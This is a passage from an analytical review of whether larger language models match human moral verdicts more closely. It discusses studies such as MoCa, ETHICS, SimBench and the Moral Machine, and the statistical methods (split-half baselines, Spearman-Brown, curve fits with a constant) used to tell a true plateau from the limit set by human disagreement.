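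Hu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that reasoning makes a model's predictions too rational for people who mostly follow rules of thumb. A bargaining-game result in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) loosely fits this explanation. Bin Tareaf gave 12 open models a game in which refusing an offer paid a fixed 40 points. Only one model, the only one trained to reason, consistently refused offers when refusing paid more. That model was good at finding the profitable answer, which may not be the answer most people would give.

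The comparisons also differ in design. Hu and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning within a single model. Takemoto pooled models that can switch reasoning on and off with models built specifically to reason. The latter may have been trained differently, so some of the benefit in the table could come from their training. Sauter and Schirmer found that switching reasoning on made only a marginal difference to the results on their dilemmas.

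### Training on human preferences

The effect of preference training is the hardest of the four to isolate, because companies rarely release the same model at each stage. An early study had a partial comparison. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, took 62 moral dilemmas from psychology papers, collected 25 people's verdicts on each, and sorted them into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". They then counted how often models landed in the same category:

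| | Same category as people | Ranking of clear cases (0.5 = chance) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie (6.7 billion parameters) | 27% | 0.45 |
| text-davinci-002 | 32% | 0.67 |
| text-davinci-003 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 0.74 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that larger models generally agreed more with people. The second column supports this more clearly than the first. People were divided on 29 of the 62 dilemmas, so a program that labeled every dilemma ambiguous would have scored 47%, higher than GPT-4's score.

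OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The model's agreement with people fell on moral cases but rose slightly on who or what had caused an event. The model also became overconfident, and its cross-entropy on the moral cases rose from 0.74 to 2.61. The fall in agreement could be partly luck, since there were only 62 dilemmas, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the versions. But the fall fits later evidence that Llama 3.1's lean towards inaction came from chatbot training, not size.

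The effect of instruction tuning also seems to depend on model size. On SimBench, it usually helped models with more than about 10 billion parameters, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model, scored better without it. Larger models may therefore do better partly because the same tuning hurts them less or helps them more.

### Larger models that move away from people

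*MoCa* also provides an early reason not to rely on overall agreement alone, which rose with model size even though the models' preference weights didn't reliably get closer to people's. Nie and colleagues calculated these weights for five factors, including whether an action benefits the person who takes it. People were more willing to accept a harmful action if it also saved the life of the person taking it. Small models shared this tendency, but larger ones didn't.

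*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern among newer models. In the study, 21 models from six companies rated 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 to 4, such as a girl taking the car after her curfew against her father's orders. The study compared these ratings with ratings from a US sample published in 2015. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human sample and leaned more strongly towards the concerns that liberals emphasise.

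The evidence for this trend is limited. Each company contributed between two and six models, and the more capable ones were usually newer, so the trend can't be attributed to size. The evidence also comes mainly from a two-dimensional plot that leaves out some of the differences between models. The human ratings were about ten years old, and public attitudes may have changed since. Still, the trend's direction is consistent with a lean from training that Takemoto's size trend might miss. Almost any model can understand a sentence about a girl taking a car, so larger models gain little from reading better, and any such lean is easier to see.

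A smaller comparison shows how an overall score can mislead in the other direction. Among the open models that Machidon and colleagues tested on their ETHICS cases were two sizes of Gemma and two of GaMS, a family based on Gemma and adapted for Slovene. These are the percentages of cases on which each matched the majority:

| Question | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | GaMS 12B | GaMS 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
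| Is this act wrong? | 91.0 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 88.0 |
| Is this a reasonable excuse? | 81.6 | 88.8 | 80.6 | 73.5 |
| Is this a reasonable expectation? | 81.0 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| Which outcome is better? | 50.5 | 87.9 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Does this person show this trait? | 88.0 | 88.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| All cases | 78.5 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 80.0 |

Gemma gained more than seven points overall, almost all of them on the question "Which outcome is better?" The smaller model scored 50.5% on that question, about what guessing would achieve. It may have misunderstood the format or kept choosing the same option. Gemma's gains and losses on the other four questions cancel out almost exactly.

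GaMS barely changed overall, gaining on some questions and losing on others. With about 100 cases per question, changes of seven or eight points could be chance. The models' full names, GaMS3-12B-Instruct and GaMS-27B, also suggest they belong to different generations. Neither pair is a strong test of the effect of size, because 27 billion parameters is only 2.25 times 12 billion. If disagreement fell as slowly as the distance on crash dilemmas does, it would drop by about 8%, for example from 20% of cases to 18.4%. Detecting that would take thousands of cases.

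### Which measures improve with size

Larger models come closer to human judgments on crash dilemmas and predict group answers more accurately. The evidence on predicting group answers is stronger because it includes a controlled experiment, but most of the questions used to measure it aren't moral. The evidence that larger models agree more with majority verdicts is weaker, and much of that improvement may appear only because small models fail to follow the question.

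Larger models don't seem to be closer to people in the reasons or concerns behind their verdicts. Kasat and colleagues found that the stage of moral reasoning shown in models' explanations varied little with model size. In the whistleblowing study, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, all five models' ratings of character and motives typically differed from people's by 1.1 to 1.4 points on a six-point scale. One of the five was Llama 3.1 8B, which is far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

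A plausible explanation is that larger models make fewer mistakes and have learned more about people, but keep the biases from their training. If so, size should help most on long or confusing cases and least on short, clear ones. Nobody has tested this directly with moral verdicts. A test would need models of several sizes with the same training, each judging short and long versions of the same cases.

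The evidence is thinnest for the newest models. None of these size comparisons includes a model released in the second half of 2026, and the whistleblowing study, from September 2026, tested models from 2024 and 2025. The most recent figures relevant to size come from Omar and colleagues' test on Scruples, in which small open models agreed with people much less than the Gemini models did. But replacing Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha by only 0.02. Google doesn't publish the models' sizes, and such a small difference could mean either that increasing size no longer improves agreement or that both models are close to the highest agreement possible on those cases.

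## Whether the gap stops at the level of human disagreement

On the 500 ETHICS cases that Machidon and colleagues used, three frontier models matched the majority verdict almost exactly as often as pairs of annotators agreed with each other. It looks as if models caught up with human agreement and then stopped. One argument implies that this had to happen:

1. Models learn to give moral verdicts from human judgments.
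2. Those judgments disagree.
3. No model can predict the part of a verdict that varies from person to person.
4. So the residual will stop falling once it reaches the level of human disagreement.

A plateau is a level at which the residual stops falling as models grow. The argument's premises show at most that the residual can't fall below some limit, which depends on the human reference. They don't show that models will reach that limit.

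### Testing the premises

Simulations by Richie and colleagues showed that a model doesn't have to reproduce the disagreements of the people it learns from, even though models learn mostly from what people write and how people rate their replies. In the simplest version, the annotators' agreement and the model's score still tended to rise and fall together across runs, with a correlation of 0.48, which may be why agreement looks like a limit.

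Training can also stop a model from using what it has learned about people. Hu and colleagues found that even the best models on SimBench often did worse than a guess that gives every answer an equal share on questions about manipulative attitudes, conspiracy theories and how funny jokes are. Human disagreement can't explain this, because that guess requires no knowledge of people. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models less likely to express such views.

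The second premise is true, but how much people disagree depends on the cases, so each dataset has its own limit.

The third premise holds only for a model that has no information about the person. On the hard kidney pair, people's earlier answers predict most of the variation between them, and the only variation a model given those answers cannot predict is each person's own wavering.

### How the limit depends on the measure

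Suppose a perfect predictor knows that exactly 60% of the public accepts the cancelled move. The table shows how far from the human reference it would still be, depending on how many people the researchers ask:

| Human reference | 3 people | 11 people | 101 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of them, drawn at random | wrong 40% of the time | wrong 40% of the time | wrong 40% of the time |
| Their majority verdict | wrong 35% of the time | wrong 25% of the time | wrong 2% of the time |
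| The share who say "acceptable" | off by 23 points | off by 12 points | off by 4 points |

Disagreement sets a lasting limit only in the first row. In the other two, the limit comes from asking too few people, so researchers can lower it by asking more.

The Moral Machine is the extreme case of the last row, because its averages come from about 40 million decisions. If people are divided over a factor, its average weight is closer to zero, and a model can match that by dividing its own answers. Sampling error in the human averages would probably add less than 0.01 to a model's distance. Chance variation in the models' answers matters more, since Takemoto gave each model only 5,000 or 10,000 scenarios. If about 1,000 of them test each factor, a model with exactly human preferences would still appear up to about 0.1 away, which is far less than the typical distance of 0.71 for a model with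 a trillion parameters.

So if distances on crash dilemmas stopped falling at 0.5, human disagreement would not be the reason. Developers might have trained models to ignore social status, which alone would leave them about 0.35 from the human average. Models might also be settling on preferences they share with each other but not with people. Takemoto found that larger models cluster more tightly around the trend, and suggests they may be converging on a common moral profile or just becoming more consistent. Either way, they could end up somewhere other than the human average.

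### Stopping short, stopping at the limit and seeming to pass it

If the gap levels off above the limit set by human disagreement, models are still making avoidable errors, which better training could reduce. If it levels off at the limit, better training won't help, but researchers could survey more people or tell the model more about each person. If a model scores better than the estimated limit, something is wrong with the test or the estimate, since no predictor can beat the true limit except by luck.

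Confusing these outcomes can be expensive. Richie and colleagues describe researchers who paid for a new set of human ratings because they believed models had reached the limit set by human agreement on existing tests of word similarity. The old tests might still have distinguished better models from worse ones.

A model can seem to pass the limit because the test data leaked into its training. A perfect predictor of how the public divides still couldn't reliably predict how a particular panel of three happened to vote, but a model that has memorised the answers can reproduce that panel's votes, including its mistakes. Rewording the cases is one way to check for this. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded its cases, and GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human ratings dropped. Memorised ratings could explain the drop, but so could a failure to respond to the new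 wording, so the result doesn't prove a leak.

Random scenarios, like those in Takemoto's study, are much harder to memorise. But journalists and researchers have written a great deal about the Moral Machine's findings, so a model's training data may include reports that people prefer to spare the young.

If the same few annotators judge every case, a model that learns their habits has a similar effect. To prevent this, researchers can test the model on judgments from people who did not contribute to its training data.

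The estimated limit may also be too low, usually because researchers have used agreement between annotators as the limit. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 systems, across six papers, that had already exceeded this limit.

A less obvious mistake is to treat reliability as the highest correlation a model can reach. Reliability is the correlation you would expect between the average ratings of two equally large groups from the same population. Both averages contain chance errors, but a perfect predictor has none, so its correlation with one group's average is the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.81, the limit is 0.90. To a researcher who took 0.81 as the limit, a model with a correlation of 0.85 would seem to have surpassed people. Maier and colleagues cite work showing that neuroscientists often make this mistake.

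Reporting more than one limit helps. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) gives one limit for a typical annotator and a higher one for an ideal model that predicts the average without any personal error.

### Fitting a curve with and without a constant

To test for a plateau, researchers can fit two curves to the gaps of models of different sizes:

- without a constant: gap = a × S^(−b)
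- with a constant: gap = c + a × S^(−b)

S is the number of parameters, *a* sets the height of the curve and *b* sets how fast it falls. The first curve keeps falling towards zero, while the second levels off at *c*.

Suppose four imaginary models rate several hundred cases on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap is the typical difference between a model's rating and the average rating from 40 people (the square root of the mean squared difference):

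| Parameters | Measured gap | Best curve without a constant | Curve with a constant of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.10 | 1.98 | 2.10 |
| 10 billion | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| 100 billion | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 billion (forecast) | | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The curve without a constant is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which suggests that the true curve is flattening out. But a curve with three adjustable numbers will nearly always fit four points well. Fitting both curves to the three smaller models and predicting the largest is a better test. The curve without a constant predicts 0.58, and the curve with one predicts 0.70, which is correct.

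Real data are much noisier, so researchers need many models and should report a range for the constant. If the range includes zero, the data don't show a plateau.

### Comparing the constant with two halves of the sample

A constant of 0.5 shows where the imaginary models would level off, but not whether human disagreement is the cause. The split-half baseline helps to answer that:

1. Randomly divide the 40 people who rated each case into two groups of 20, and average each group's ratings.
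2. Measure the gap between the two sets of averages in the same way as the gap between a model and people.
3. Repeat this with many random divisions and take the mean.
4. Halve the result to get the gap that a perfect predictor would have from the average of all 40.

The last step is necessary because each half has only 20 people and both halves contain chance errors, so the gap between them is twice as large as the typical error in the full average.

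Suppose the gap between halves is 0.6. A perfect predictor would then have a gap of 0.3, so models that level off at 0.5 would still be 0.2 above the limit. A researcher who forgot to halve the baseline would compare 0.5 with 0.6 and wrongly conclude that the models had outperformed people.

The squares of the sampling error (0.3) and the models' own error add up to the square of the plateau (0.5), so the models' own error is √(0.5² − 0.3²), or 0.4. Most of the plateau therefore comes from the models rather than from the limited number of people sampled.

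For correlations, the equivalent is the Spearman-Brown correction. If the two halves correlate at *r*, the reliability of the full average is 2r / (1 + r), and the limit is the square root of that. A correlation of 0.68 between halves gives a reliability of 0.81 and a limit of 0.90.

Published studies of moral verdicts don't seem to include this baseline, but *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) calculates one for a related task, which tests whether models can predict how ratings of everyday behaviour differ between societies. The study splits each society's respondents into two halves and correlates the halves across societies for each scenario. It finds an average limit of 0.90, so about a fifth of the variation between societies in the survey is sampling noise.

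The study also estimates how consistent each model is by comparing the mean of its first two answers with the mean of its third and fourth. This allows a correction for randomness in both the model and human answers. But the corrected average leaves out any scenario for which a model gives every society the same rating, because the model's consistency can't be calculated there. The model has completely missed the differences between societies in those scenarios, so leaving them out could make the corrected score too high.

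### Adding annotators to the same cases

Researchers can also collect verdicts from new people on the same cases and see how the scores change. In the earlier example in which 80% of people give the more common verdict on every case, three kinds of model would score as follows:

| | Majority of the original three | Majority of eleven new people |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 90% | 99% |
| Gives the more common verdict on 90% of cases | 82% | 89% |
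| Has memorised the original majority verdicts | 100% | 89% |

If a model's score rises to nearly 100%, most of its earlier misses came from having too few annotators. If the score rises but stops well below that, the model is making errors of its own. A drop in the score suggests leaked data or learned habits, as long as the new annotators come from the same population as the original ones.

The test doesn't work on cases that divide the public evenly, because which verdict gets the majority is then a matter of luck, even in a large panel. For those cases, researchers should compare the shares of people who give each verdict.

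### Checking where the errors fall

A perfect predictor misses a panel's majority verdict only when the panel votes against the more common view. In the 80–20 example, 92% of those misses would be cases where the panel of three was split. The predictor would contradict a unanimous panel on fewer than 1% of cases. A model that contradicts unanimous panels much more often than that hasn't reached the limit, even if its total score suggests it has.

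Checking whether the gap stops at the level of human disagreement requires majority verdicts or an estimate of how well a perfect predictor would do. Showing that a model is further from the human distribution on divided cases isn't enough, because this is true of any model that gives consistent verdicts.

Sauter and Schirmer used dilemmas about breaking moral rules to calculate "boundary mass", a measure of how often judgments fall close to an even split. It was 0.6 for people but 0.2 or less for the Claude 4.5 and GPT models. These models often gave firm judgments where people were divided. A model that reproduced the human distribution would have been divided in those cases too, so much of the gap there is probably the models' own error.

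### What the published results can show

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a constant term to moral verdicts. Takemoto compared the power law with three other curves, but none of the four levels off at an adjustable height. The power law fit only slightly better than a logarithmic curve (R² of 0.50 compared with 0.47), so the data barely distinguish between similar shapes.

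A curve with a constant of 0.35, the distance that would remain if models ignored social status, would fit the trend almost equally well:

| Parameters | Takemoto's curve | A curve with a constant of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 10 billion | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 100 billion | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 1 million billion (forecast) | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Within the range of existing models, the curves never differ by more than about 2%, while a typical model is 20% to 25% above or below the trend. The study's results therefore fit both a steady fall towards zero and a plateau at 0.35. Takemoto has published every model's distance, so anyone could fit the constant, but the range of plausible values would be wide.

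Ziems and colleagues also fitted curves without a constant, and their forecast for Myanmar shows the risk of doing so. The best model's predictions of survey answers there diverged from the real answers by 0.48, measured as Σ p log(p/q). They estimate that this would approach zero with about 83 times more computing power. In their calculation, the divergence falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in computing power, so it would soon drop below zero, which is impossible. If 0.25 is instead the exponent of a power law, the form they give for their curves, the 83-fold increase would only bring the divergence down to about 0.16. Because of sampling error, even a perfect prediction would have an average divergence of about 0.05 on a four-option question with 30 responses.

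Ziems and colleagues also trained small models further on data from psychology experiments and tested them on five tasks where scale had helped little. On four of the five, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not do detectably better than much smaller ones. They conclude that scale alone isn't enough to close the gap on these tasks. That may be right, but they don't estimate how predictable people's choices were, so some of the models could already have been predicting those choices nearly as well as possible.

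Other results can be sorted more easily, though none comes from a series of models large enough to show a plateau:

- **Everyday norms.** Two random halves of the sample collected by Strimling and colleagues would differ by about 0.5 points, and the limit is half of that. Even GPT-4.5's error is larger than the gap between the halves, so any plateau at this level would be well short of the limit.
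- **Forum dilemmas.** The OpenAI models that Russo and colleagues tested were also well short of the limit on the most divided dilemmas.
- **SimBench.** Even the best score was too low for sampling error to explain, but Hu and colleagues don't estimate a limit for the whole benchmark.
- **Scruples action pairs.** The best model in 2020 was about six points short of the estimated limit. Lourie and colleagues collected five extra verdicts on each test pair, so researchers could try the added-annotators test on current models. They had screened the workers partly by how well they agreed with each other, so the limit may be too high for the general public.

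In the newest results, from Omar and colleagues' test on Scruples, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, above the human agreement of 0.38. It may not have passed the limit, which could be as high as about 0.62 (the square root of 0.38), and the published figures don't show how close it came.

The cluster of scores near 88% on the ETHICS cases is also ambiguous. With three annotators per case and 88.1% agreement between pairs, a perfect predictor would match the majority on between 88% and 99% of cases, so the frontier models could be at the limit set by human disagreement or up to ten points below it. For the limit to be as low as 88%, nearly a quarter of the cases would have to divide the public evenly and the rest would have to be unanimous, which is unlikely because ETHICS left out cases on which its own workers disagreed. The models have therefore probably levelled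 off below the limit, if they have levelled off at all. Collecting ten new verdicts on each case, 5,000 in all, would do much to settle the question.
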